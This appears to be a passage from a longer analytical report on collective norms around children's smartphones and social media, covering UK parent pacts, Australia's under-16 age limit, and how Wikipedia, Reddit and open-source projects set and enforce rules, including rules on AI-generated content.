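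The pact alone can't explain this, since it began four months after Cunningham Hill acted. In May 2024 the heads of 33 local primary schools wrote jointly to parents, asking them to delay smartphones until age 14. According to Smartphone Free Childhood's *Cunningham Hill Infant and Junior Schools, St Albans*, the school also banned phones from its premises and appointed a parent in every year group to keep the others informed and committed. The ban probably mattered least. One of the heads, Matthew Tavender, said he had not heard a phone in school for ten years, and the trouble came from messages pupils sent one another at home. Some of it continued among the few who kept their smartphones, and in October 2024 the school had to warn parents about inappropriate messages.

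### Effects on children's mental health

Veramendi used the uneven spread of the pact to estimate its effect on mental health across England. Simply comparing schools with many and few signatories would be misleading, because parents who sign tend to be better off. At the 329 state primary schools where at least a fifth of families had signed by June 2026, 10.5 per cent of pupils were eligible for free school meals, compared with 26 per cent at the roughly 12,000 schools where fewer than 5 per cent of families had signed.

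Veramendi therefore used a matched difference-in-differences design, comparing each high-uptake school with three low-uptake schools similar in size, local deprivation, free school meals and recorded mental-health need in 2021–23. The estimated effect is the change in need at the high-uptake schools after February 2024 minus the change at their matches. For example, if need rose by 7 per 1,000 pupils at the high-uptake schools and by 10 at their matches, the estimated effect would be a fall of 3 per 1,000.

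The study uses two measures of need. The first comes from a census each January, in which schools record how many pupils have social, emotional and mental health needs, a category that includes anxiety, self-harm and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The second is the number of children in each neighbourhood who receive Disability Living Allowance, a cash benefit, for a psychiatric condition. The government publishes these figures, and officials rather than schools decide the claims.

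Recorded need at the high-uptake schools was 8.2 per cent lower than the trend at matched schools implied, and disability claims nearby were 6 per cent lower. From the first year to the second, the gap grew from about 7 to 9 per cent for recorded need and from 4 to 8 per cent for claims. These falls are relative to a rising trend, and high-uptake schools still recorded more need than in 2021–23. An 8 per cent fall is 2.9 pupils per 1,000, or less than one child in a primary school of 280.

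If the pact caused these falls, they should be larger where more parents signed.

| Share of families signed | Schools | Change in recorded need | Change in disability claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 1,099 | −2.9% | −3.6% |
| At least 20% | 329 | −8.2% | −6.0% |
| At least 30% | 116 | −8.7% | −7.7% |
| At least 40% | 40 | −24.9% | −7.2% |

The falls are larger at a fifth than at a tenth, but the pattern above a fifth is uncertain. The 8.7 per cent figure could be due to chance, and the bottom row is based on only 40 schools, which are also included in every row above.

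The effect should also be larger among young children, since most older ones already had smartphones when the campaign began. Disability claims fell by 8.7 per cent at ages 5 to 10 and by 3.9 per cent at ages 11 to 15. The gap of 4.8 percentage points fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because its margin of error is about 6 points if the two estimates are treated as independent. Claims fell by 7.8 per cent among girls and by 3.6 per cent among boys, though the figure for boys could be due to chance.

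Veramendi also ran several placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Delaying smartphones should not change the number of autistic children or depressed adults, and neither changed noticeably in the high-uptake areas. Claims for developmental conditions such as learning difficulties changed little, while claims for behavioural conditions fell by about 10 per cent. Veramendi then drew 200 random sets of low-uptake schools, spread across districts in the same way as the high-uptake schools, and treated them as if their parents had signed. None of these sets showed as large a fall in disability claims.

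One test was less reassuring. Veramendi repeated the calculation on data from before the campaign, as if it had started in February 2022, two years before it did. Recorded need showed almost no effect, as it should, but disability claims showed a fall of 1.2 per 1,000 children. That is over a third of the real estimate of 3.0, and only just within the range expected from chance. Disability claims in the high-uptake areas may already have been falling relative to their matched areas before the campaign began.

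Comparing behavioural and developmental claims in the same area avoids this problem, because it cancels any trend they share. With this method, the estimated fall in behavioural claims is 1.7 per 1,000 after the true date, and there is no fall after the false one. The school result is less robust. Two alternative methods reduce it from 2.9 pupils per 1,000 to 1.7 and 2.0, and both margins of error include zero.

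### What else could explain the results

Parents chose whether to sign, and those who did may differ from others in ways the matching did not account for. Veramendi argues that parental engagement could explain the results only if it began to matter in 2024, mainly affected younger children and did not affect autism and developmental claims. But joining the campaign could have had that effect. Parents who had recently heard talks about screens and sleep might also have limited tablets, enforced bedtimes and sent their children outside more. Cunningham Hill encouraged outdoor play alongside its phone policy. The norm would still have helped children in that case, but a family that only withheld a smartphone could not expect the same benefit.

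Veramendi counted how many families had signed but did not observe which children owned smartphones. Signatures may understate the change, as they did at Cunningham Hill, where families had signed for 38 per cent of pupils even though almost nobody in the top year had a smartphone. Elsewhere, parents may have signed and later bought their child a smartphone anyway.

Schools also have wide discretion in recording mental-health need. Earlier research found that differences between schools account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in whether similar children are identified as having special educational needs. Because the method looks at changes over time, a school that has always been strict or lenient does not distort the comparison, but a school that became stricter in 2024 would.

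The disability figures are less open to this problem because schools do not decide the claims. But parents start the claims, and officials usually decide them without examining the child, relying partly on a form the parents fill in. If parents in a community became less inclined to see restlessness as a disorder, claims would fall even if the children had not changed. The number of developmental claims held steady, which is evidence against a general reluctance to apply, but parents may still have changed how they see behaviour.

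The largest effect that Veramendi infers is hard to believe. Children usually receive disability support for years, so a modest fall in the number receiving it implies a steeper fall in new awards. On this basis, Veramendi suggests that new awards for behavioural conditions fell by about 40 per cent among children aged 5 to 10. That is larger than the share of British children in this age group who have a smartphone, which is roughly 36 per cent when the figure for ages 5 to 7, about a quarter, is combined with those for older children.

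If the campaign had removed all of those phones, owning one would have to nearly triple a child's chance of a new award to account for a 40 per cent fall. If it had removed half of them, owning one would have to multiply that chance about twelvefold. Phones may also harm classmates who don't have them, for instance when bullying in a group chat continues at school, but more likely, the estimate is too high or something besides phones changed.

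The data end two years after the campaign began, so they can't show whether children who wait are better off at 16 or have the same problems later. The study gives good reason to think something improved in these communities, but it is much less certain how large the improvement was and how much of it came from delaying phones.

### Banning phones during the school day

School rules are a more common response. In England, a survey by the Children's Commissioner (2025), an official who represents children's interests, found that 99.8 per cent of primary schools restricted phones. Almost all the high-uptake schools and their matches will have had such rules, so the rules are unlikely to explain the differences Veramendi found.

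School-day phone bans have had mixed results. Goodyear and colleagues compared 20 English secondary schools with restrictive phone policies to ten with permissive ones. Pupils at the restrictive schools did not use phones less overall, and their mental well-being was no better. In an earlier English study, bans raised low-achieving pupils' test scores, but researchers who repeated the study in Sweden found no effect. In Norway, bans did not change average grades or mental health, but they reduced bullying, and girls got better grades and used less psychological health care.

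Reynolds and colleagues interviewed Irish pupils about the phone bans at their schools and reported that the stricter the ban, the harder pupils tried to get round it. School bans also don't cover evenings and weekends, when most of the messages that worried Cunningham Hill were sent, but delaying ownership does. Most of the research on bans concerns teenagers, while Veramendi's strongest results concern children under 11, so it doesn't follow that delay works better than a ban.

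### Why many pacts never take off

In most schools, far fewer than a fifth of families sign. Four in ten English primary schools in Veramendi's data had no signatures, and the median among the rest was 2 per cent. In a school of 280 pupils, that is five or six signatures spread over seven year groups. A parent who checks the list there finds at most one other family in the same year, which may be more discouraging than having no list.

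A pact's chance of getting past this stage depends mostly on whether it has at least one motivated parent and a supportive local group. Campaigns can stall if other parents feel the organiser is judging them, and teachers are often reluctant to press families who aren't interested. Uptake therefore varies greatly even within a town. In Hitchin, near St Albans, it ranges from 57 per cent at one primary school to 3 per cent at another.

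Some parents have practical reasons to refuse. In *Why are voluntary smartphone codes not working in all schools?*, the psychotherapist Colman Noctor writes that parents who respond warmly to talks about the codes do not always fully support them. Parents who work irregular hours or live apart often want to reach their children and see where they are. Noctor replies that a basic phone or a child's watch can do this without giving the child access to the whole internet.

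But a basic phone can also carry a stigma. A deputy head in London told Bancroft that passers-by sometimes mistook old Nokias for drug dealers' "burner" phones, and that some parents feared that people would racially stereotype children who carried them. Following the norm could do those families more harm than breaking it.

These obstacles help explain why the pact has done best in affluent areas. It suits parents who know one another, have time to organise and can manage without tracking their children. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, asked in 2023 whether a voluntary approach from a town like Greystones could take hold nationwide. Veramendi's results don't show whether it could, because even the less affluent half of the high-uptake areas were only about as deprived as the average English neighbourhood.

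The British pledge also continues after the group of parents who made it has split up. English children leave primary school at 11, three years before the pledge ends, and join classmates from other schools whose parents may not have signed it. The Greystones code avoids this problem by ending when secondary school begins. In March 2026, 58 secondary schools in Surrey tried to extend the norm by sending a county-wide letter in support of delay. Tavender would prefer national bans on phones and social media for children, so that schools no longer had to persuade families one at a time.

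## Why teenagers stay on social media, and what Australia's age limit changed

Australia has the kind of national rule that Tavender wanted. Since 10 December 2025 its law has required the main social media platforms to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Teenagers could have left on their own, or agreed with their friends to leave together. Economists have studied why so few do, though their subjects were college students, a little older than the children the law covers.

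### The price of quitting alone

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that many students use TikTok and Instagram because everyone around them does, and would prefer that neither existed. Such a product is a collective trap. Economists usually value a free app by asking how much money someone would need to give it up. That figure can mislead because it measures how much worse off a user would be as the only person without the app, and the same user might be happiest if nobody had it.

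The researchers asked American students to put a price on both situations. They surveyed TikTok users and non-users in July 2023 and did the same for Instagram later that summer, according to the article's November 2024 draft.

Each student first gave a price for deactivating their own account for four weeks while everybody else stayed. A computer would then draw an offer at random. Students whose price was below the offer would be paid the full offer to deactivate, and those whose price was above it would keep their accounts. Students therefore did best by giving their true price. Someone who would quit for $50 but asks for $70 loses out if the offer is $60, and someone who would quit for $50 but asks for only $30 may have to quit for $40.

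The students then stated a new price for quitting, this time on the understanding that the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to quit too. Finally, they stated a price for a shutdown that would deactivate every participant's account, including their own. They could make this last price negative by turning down money offered for leaving everyone's accounts open.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
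|---|---|---|
| Average payment users want to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users want when the researchers have asked others to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would pay for everyone to quit | 83% | 56% |

About nine in ten users wanted to be paid to quit the platform while others stayed. But most TikTok users and nearly half of Instagram users would have paid to remove the platform from their whole campus.

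A little algebra shows how one person can hold both preferences. Set a student's well-being at zero when nobody uses the platform. Let *u*₁ be the well-being of someone who uses it when others do, and *u*₀ that of someone who stays off while others use it. The price of quitting alone is *u*₁ − *u*₀, and the value of the platform's existence is *u*₁. A user is trapped when

*u*₁ − *u*₀ > 0 and *u*₁ < 0

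For the average TikTok user, *u*₁ is −$24 and *u*₁ − *u*₀ is $55, so *u*₀ is −$79. Using TikTok leaves this student $24 worse off than if it did not exist, but not using it while others do would leave them $79 worse off. The same calculation for Instagram gives a *u*₀ of −$53. Students who did not use the platforms put their own losses at $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. These losses are somewhat smaller, as one would expect of people who had chosen to stay off, though only 25 non-users gave a figure for Instagram.

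The students' own explanations fit this account. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports the reasons users gave for staying on a platform they wanted gone. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40 per cent of these users on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram. A general dislike of phones or technology companies cannot explain the results, because only 5 per cent of students wanted a world without map apps.

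A company can profit from this fear by making life worse for people who don't use its product. The researchers give the example of the iPhone, which shows texts from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue, so everyone can see who does not own an iPhone.

### Why a pact among students might fail

Parents who delay giving their children smartphones have less reason to give in when other families are waiting too. The payment the students wanted for quitting TikTok fell by only 29 per cent, from $55 to $39, when they expected others to leave, and for Instagram it fell by 21 per cent. About 70 per cent of users on each platform would still have wanted payment to quit.

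The average student would therefore rather have everyone quit than no one, but would like it even better if only the others quit. This is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a coordination problem, so each student would have a reason to break a promise to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may enjoy being among the few with access, or may want the platform's information without its social demands.

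The experiment may understate how much it would help if more people left together. Participants estimated that fellow college students made up about 60 per cent of their mutual friends on Instagram, so many of their friends would have stayed. People might be more likely to keep to a pact that also covered those friends.

The dollar amounts are also less reliable than they look. The students were all adults, and about seven in ten of the users were women. Only 57 per cent of eligible TikTok users and 46 per cent of eligible Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. The campus-wide shutdown depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, and the researchers never reached that number. Participants had put the chance of success at 45 per cent on average, so many of them were putting a price on a shutdown they did not expect to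 happen.

When asked a simpler question, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, compared with the 60 per cent who would have paid for a month without it on campus. Both answers could be sincere, since a month's break is a much smaller thing to want. For Instagram, the simpler question produced the higher figure, 57 per cent compared with 46. Many students are clearly in a trap, but the estimate of how many depends on the question, and nobody has run the experiment on 13-year-olds.

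### The old minimum age of 13

Most platforms already had a minimum age of 13 before Australia acted. It comes from a 1998 American privacy law, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect data from younger children. Platforms avoided that duty by asking new users for their date of birth and turning away anyone whose answer put them under 13, but a child could get in by typing an earlier year.

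Parents often helped their children get around age limits. In *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (2011), danah boyd and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American parents. More than half of those with a 12-year-old said the child had a Facebook account, and about three-quarters of those parents had helped set it up.

The age limit of 13 was clear, but nobody lost anything when a child broke it. Parents and the platform were best placed to notice, although parents had often agreed to the breach and the platform gained a user. Where children's friends were already on Facebook, a parent who insisted on the limit would have made their own child bear the disadvantages of quitting alone.

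### How a law can change a norm

Stronger phone laws for drivers may have worked partly through their expressive effect. McAdams, whose account of esteem appears earlier, explains one way this can happen. Because politicians want votes, a new law is evidence of what most people approve of, and anyone who cares about approval has reason to adjust their behaviour. A law can also help people who already disapprove, such as parents, by giving them a rule to point to, like the sign in a quiet carriage.

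Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck found evidence for the first part of this process in a 2017 study of the US Supreme Court's ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. After the ruling, Americans thought more of their fellow citizens supported same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change. An official decision can therefore change what people think others believe before it changes their own views.

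The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000) that a law can fail to do this if it is too severe. Police, prosecutors and jurors share the norms of their society, so if a law condemns some conduct much more harshly than they do, they hesitate to arrest, charge or convict. The public then sees people break the law without consequences and concludes that the conduct is acceptable. A severe law can therefore strengthen the norm it opposes. Kahan recommends penalties only slightly harsher than public opinion supports, so that officials will impose them, opinion will move a little, and legislators can then go further.

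### The first three months in Australia

When Australia's law began, platforms that failed to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts faced a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and a child may still watch whatever a platform shows to people without an account. So if children changed their behaviour, it was either because platforms removed their accounts or because the law and its publicity changed what they and their parents thought.

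The online safety regulator, eSafety, is following families for two years with help from Stanford University's Social Media Lab. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, gave shortly before or around the time the law took effect with those they gave in March and April 2026. The restricted platforms in the study were Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

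| Share of children or parents | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who say accounts are common among their child's peers | 73.4% | 60.0% |
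| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents who worry that their child will be left out | 27.7% | 28.4% |
| Parents who support the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

The changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant. The share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. Of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the law but not after it. Ten of those 13 kept using a restricted platform without an account, and three stopped. Another five had an account only at the second survey. About three in five children used social media every day, both before and after the law.

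Children who lose their accounts but keep watching generally can't post or send messages. Some friends moved their conversations elsewhere. The share of children using messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent, and one parent said their daughter had swapped phone numbers with her friends before the law began and set up a WhatsApp group. Sleep, self-esteem and psychological distress did not change, as might be expected when so few children had stopped using the platforms.

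eSafety had no comparison group, since the law covered every child in the analysis. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, and more children open accounts as they grow up, so the real effect on accounts may be somewhat larger than the fall suggests.

A study in the British Medical Journal by researchers at the University of Newcastle, in Australia, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the law until three months after it began. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, who offer a rough comparison because the law did not cover them. If use at 14 and 15 would also have risen without the law, the law had more effect than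 the slight fall implies, but the evidence for this is weak.

### What people believed about one another

Beliefs changed more than use did. Fewer children thought that most people their age were on social media, and fewer parents felt pressure from other parents. One child aged 10 to 12 told eSafety that the law "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". People who escape a collective trap should feel this kind of relief, and parents in Greystones felt something similar when they learned that others shared their worries.

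These are mostly empirical expectations rather than normative ones. The survey had no question about whether children's friends would disapprove of someone who kept an account. It included a question about the right age to have one, but only after the law began. Children's answers averaged 13.6 years, close to the old limit, while parents' averaged just over 15, with a median of 16. Parents may now have a norm that supports the law, but the children show little sign of one.

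The changed beliefs could be an expressive effect of the law. Views of other people shifted while parents' support for the law did not, which matches the pattern Tankard and Paluck found. But children may also have noticed that some friends had lost accounts, and a national advertising campaign and constant news coverage accompanied the law. eSafety suggests that this publicity, rather than the experience of losing accounts, may explain the shift.

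Some children may also underestimate how many of their peers still use social media. Three months after the law began, about a quarter of children did not agree that most people their age used social media, although more than four in five were using it. Children who think their friends have left will feel less need to join, but that need may return once they find out their friends are still there.

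Concealment could delay that discovery. Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. Some parents probably assumed the law was working. Others had children who were hiding their use, and one parent said their child had deleted the apps and then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs". Parents who don't know their children are using social media can't disapprove of it or help if something goes wrong online.

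### Weak age checks or unchanged norms

eSafety blames the platforms for the small effect. Of the children who still had an account, half said that a platform had never asked them to prove their age, and 18 per cent said that a check had got their age wrong. Only 7 per cent had used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and 11 per cent said a parent had helped them get round a check. Most children had little need for tricks.

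The regulator has an interest in this explanation, because the alternative is that its law does not work, but other surveys also support the explanation. *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) describes a commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile, in which only 31 per cent of children had ever had a face scan to check their age, and close to half of those scanned had passed as over 16.

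Children's own wishes matter too. Of those who kept an account, 37 per cent had one listing their age as 16 or over. In the Newcastle study, 15 to 19 per cent of adolescents had used a fake account, and on some platforms up to 29 per cent had used someone else's. If the norm among children had changed, many would have left without waiting for a platform to check their age.

Children were able to stay because checks were weak, and wanted to because of their norms, but the weak checks probably account for more of the early result. If platforms had closed the accounts of every child who had escaped a check, and none had found a way back, the share of children with accounts could have fallen to about 21 per cent instead of 42. That is the most that better checks of those children could have achieved. Viewing would have fallen much less, because most children who lost all their accounts kept watching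 without one.

Kahan's theory explains only part of this failure. Two-thirds of parents support the law, so it is not far from their views, and the regulator wants to enforce it. The platforms are the reluctant enforcers, and they have a commercial reason to keep young users whatever their staff think of the law. The other half of the theory is more worrying for Australia, because a child who keeps an account for months without anyone objecting may conclude that the rule isn't serious.

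A law that works only partly also leaves the trap in place. The students in the American experiment would have paid for everyone to quit, and an age limit that nearly all children followed might give Australian teenagers something similar. But most of their friends are still online, so children who obey the limit miss out as they would if they had quit alone.

### Later results and the government's reply

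The effect had not obviously grown by the middle of 2026. In July, researchers from James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 for a study published that December in JAMA Pediatrics. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. They spent about as much time on social media each day as a different group had in February 2024. The sample is small, and the earlier survey took place almost two years before the law began, so it doesn't reliably show how much these teenagers would have used social media without the law.

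The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta had closed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by December. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that the government had counted more than 5 million closed accounts across all platforms by June. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, some perhaps long abandoned. The number of closed accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many children have left social media.

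The government responded in June by announcing that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let eSafety demand evidence of what platforms had done. By October eSafety was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to the communications minister, quoted in *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reddit is challenging the law in Australia's highest court, where the government has defended the law as a modest curb on political expression.

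Ministers also ask for patience. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government likened the law to minimum drinking ages. When the government announced the higher penalties in June, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was heartened by the "shift in conversation", AdNews reported. The Newcastle researchers agree that the full effect may take years to appear. The comparison with alcohol has a weakness. A shop assistant can see the customer and ask for identification, but half of the children who kept accounts said a platform had never asked.

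If the age limit works better over time, it will most likely be because of younger children. A 14-year-old who leaves Snapchat loses contact with friends, which wouldn't happen to a 10-year-old whose classmates never join. In eSafety's results, parents of children aged 10 to 12 reported less pressure to conform and parents of older children did not, which may be an early sign of this. eSafety plans further surveys until late 2027, which should show whether the younger children wait until 16 or join at 13 as their older siblings did.

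Britain plans a similar ban, and Xinhua lists France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among the other countries preparing such laws. British parents who sign the Parent Pact already promise to keep their children off social media until 16. A law with the same age limit would give them support from outside their own school. But most British schools have few signatories or none, so the law's effect would still depend largely on how well platforms check ages.

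## Online communities that set and enforce their own rules

Australia depends on platforms to enforce its age limit, but platforms lose users when they enforce it. Volunteers who run an online community have more reason to enforce its rules, because they wrote them and have to clean up when people break them. Many of these communities now deal with AI-generated text and code using the methods they already used against abuse and spam.

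### Rules and moderators on Reddit

Reddit consists of many thousands of forums, each with its own written rules. A forum's volunteer moderators can delete a comment or ban the person who wrote it. Readers vote comments up or down, which gives each account a public score. Some forums hold comments from new or low-scoring accounts until a moderator has read them.

A ban hurts only people who value their accounts. Someone with ten years of comments under one name loses a reputation, but a newcomer, who is also the least likely to know the rules, can open another account in minutes. Moderators' power also depends on the company that owns the site. In June 2023, thousands of Reddit forums closed in protest at new charges for outside apps, and Reddit told moderators that it could replace those who kept their forums shut.

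Matias (2019), in *Preventing Online Harassment and Increasing Group Participation*, tested a way of reaching newcomers on Reddit's science forum, which had 13 million subscribers. For a month in 2016, a random selection of new discussions opened with a notice about the rules. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and mentioned that the forum had 1,200 moderators.

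Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5 per cent chance of following the rules. The notice raised that by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomers taking part by 70 per cent on average, perhaps because people who dislike abusive arguments expected fewer of them.

The notice may still have given moderators more work, because more newcomers commented when it was shown. If 100 newcomers commented on a set of discussions without the notice, about 48 of them would break the rules. With the notice, 170 would comment and about 39 per cent of them, or 66 people, would break the rules.

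The experiment shows that a community can change behaviour without changing its penalties, just by making sure people know the rules. It doesn't show which part of the notice worked, because the notice told newcomers what was forbidden, warned them that moderators would delete it, and suggested that many people were watching. Matias also measured compliance by what moderators left up, so any abuse they missed counted as good behaviour.

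### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and every edit stays on public record under the name of the account that made it. Editors choose administrators from among themselves, who can delete pages and block accounts. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put real effort into what they add, so that others don't have to clean up after them. Chatbots strain this norm because someone can now produce a plausible article in a minute, while a volunteer may need hours to check it.

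Wikipedia's first strong rule on AI-generated articles covered only obvious cases. In August 2025 editors let administrators delete some of these articles immediately, without the usual week of discussion. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* explained that people could produce bogus content faster than volunteers could remove it. According to Slashdot's summary of the policy, the main grounds for immediate deletion are phrases that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or citations to papers that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject.

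Any editor can request such a deletion, but under Wikipedia's *Criteria for speedy deletion* only an administrator can carry it out. The tests detect carelessness more than AI use. An author who didn't use AI will rarely fail them, and one who did will pass after deleting the stray phrase and fixing the citations.

The rules then became broader. A guideline of 24 November 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduces, told editors not to use language models to write new articles "from scratch". On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite any article text. One explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, was that reports about AI had been "overwhelming" editors. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports that over 40 editors took part in the discussion and nearly all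 supported the ban. They were a tiny fraction of the people who must follow it, since more than 100,000 accounts edit the English Wikipedia in a typical month. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds.

Wikipedia's guideline against writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggestions for polishing their own prose if the model adds no content, and they may use one to translate articles under separate rules. The guideline also forbids punishing editors on the evidence of style alone, which protects people who happen to write like a chatbot.

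By June 2026, Wikipedia also had a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which allows anyone to undo a whole series of edits by a heavy offender without checking each one. The offender must have stopped editing, have admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or have been blocked for AI use and had time to appeal. Otherwise, editors must first agree on the removal at a noticeboard, a public page for discussing such cases. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. If the offender wrote nearly all of an article, an editor can propose deleting it, and an administrator deletes it after five days if nobody objects.

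The newest measure is a warning in the English Wikipedia's visual editor, reported in the Taiwanese news article *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026). Since 24 September 2026, it has appeared when people paste in a long passage with hidden information showing that the text came from ChatGPT, Claude or another well-known chatbot. They can keep the text but must give a reason. Much like Matias's notice, the warning reminds people of the rule as they break it, but anyone who retypes the text or strips out the hidden information will not see it.

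### Compliance and workload

The best figures on compliance come from Wiki Education, an American charity that helps university students write Wikipedia articles for their courses. It runs the students' edits through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of added text that Pangram flagged rose after ChatGPT's launch and peaked in spring 2025. Wiki Education then began training students not to paste from chatbots and emailing those whose text Pangram flagged. The share has since fallen to just above 10 per cent.

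When the detector flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the student to show which passage of the source supports each claim. The student may put the text back only if they can do this, but there is no disciplinary hearing if they can't.

The fall suggests that a clear rule with quick feedback works on students who have a teacher and a grade to think about. It is weaker evidence about ordinary editors, and there was no comparison group. Wiki Education says it cannot tell how much AI text Pangram misses, so some students may have learned to disguise their AI use instead of stopping.

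Elsewhere on Wikipedia, volunteers mark a suspect page with a tag that puts a warning banner at the top. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected all 11,882 tags that editors placed between October 2024 and September 2026. Three of the 797 editors placed 70 per cent of them. A system like this can fail if a few people get tired of it, but the work has begun to spread. Between June and September 2026, the busiest editor's share fell from 53 to 25 per cent, while the number of people placing tags each month rose from 128 to 163.

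### Why detection is difficult

In most of the laboratory studies that Morgenstern and colleagues review, untrained readers do little better than chance at telling AI text from human text. Practice helps, and Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90 per cent of the time. The guide still tells editors not to put too much trust in their own impressions.

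The warning is justified, because even a 90 per cent success rate can produce mostly false accusations when few articles are AI-generated. In a 2024 study, Creston Brooks and colleagues found that detectors flagged about 5 per cent of new English Wikipedia articles as AI-generated. If that is the true share, 50 of every 1,000 new articles come from AI. A reader who correctly identifies 90 per cent of both AI and human articles will catch 45 of those 50 but also flag 95 of the 950 human articles, so about two-thirds of the accusations will be false. If the reader checks only pages that already seem suspicious, and half of those come from AI, only one accusation in ten will be false. Editors are therefore much less likely to accuse someone falsely if they start from other evidence, such as a citation that doesn't check out.

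The signs people associate with AI writing also depend on the setting. Morgenstern and colleagues surveyed 74 students in Vermont, who mostly thought AI writing was neutral and unemotional, while Wikipedia's editors complained that it was promotional and too enthusiastic. Each group suspected text that broke its own norms, which call for feeling between friends and restraint in an encyclopedia. Someone who hasn't learned those norms may be accused of using AI. Detection software has a similar bias. In one test of 14 detectors, accuracy on human writing fell from 96 to 76 per cent when the text had been machine-translated into English.

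Better AI makes AI-written text harder to detect, because the old clues were mostly mistakes. Newer chatbots invent sources less often and are more likely to cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. 林 describes an AI-written passage in an article about a beetle species that cited real but irrelevant German and French works, the French one about a different creature. Readers can easily spot a leftover chatbot phrase, but to find this kind of error they have to get the source and read it.

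Publishing the signs of AI writing also helps people hide them. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of these signs, and a free tool called Humanizer uses it to remove them from text. By November 2026, more than 63,000 users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had bookmarked the tool. Wikipedia's guide to the signs warns editors about a milder form of the same problem. Editors who tidy up the odd formatting but leave the false claims make it harder for others to spot that the page is AI-written.

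### Open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers. A few experienced members, called maintainers, review each change before it is added. These projects have made very different rules about AI.

Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has one of the strictest community rules on AI. In April 2024 its elected council banned any contribution made with the help of AI language tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The ban relies mainly on contributors' honesty, because good AI-written code is hard to tell from code written by people.

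Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, may use AI tools. By early 2026, the project's documentation asked them to disclose this by naming the tool in a line beginning "Assisted-by". A human, not an AI tool, must still sign each change and accept responsibility for it. Linus Torvalds, who founded the project, said in January 2026 that people who submit junk would never label it as AI, so the rules were for those acting in good faith.

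The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had the most trouble with reports of security flaws. They paid for genuine reports, and chatbots made it easy to write convincing ones about flaws that didn't exist. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI junk and only about one in twenty had identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four volunteers, sometimes for hours. The project already required people to disclose AI use and said it would ban those who sent junk. In January 2026 it also stopped paying for reports.

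| Community | Rule on AI | How breaches come to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | No AI-written article text, except in translation and light editing | Suspicious text, false citations, the editor's other edits | Removal of the text, then a block |
| Gentoo | No AI-assisted contributions | Admission or a reviewer's suspicion | Rejection |
| Linux kernel | Name the tool and take responsibility | Disclosure and ordinary code review | Rejection or closer scrutiny |
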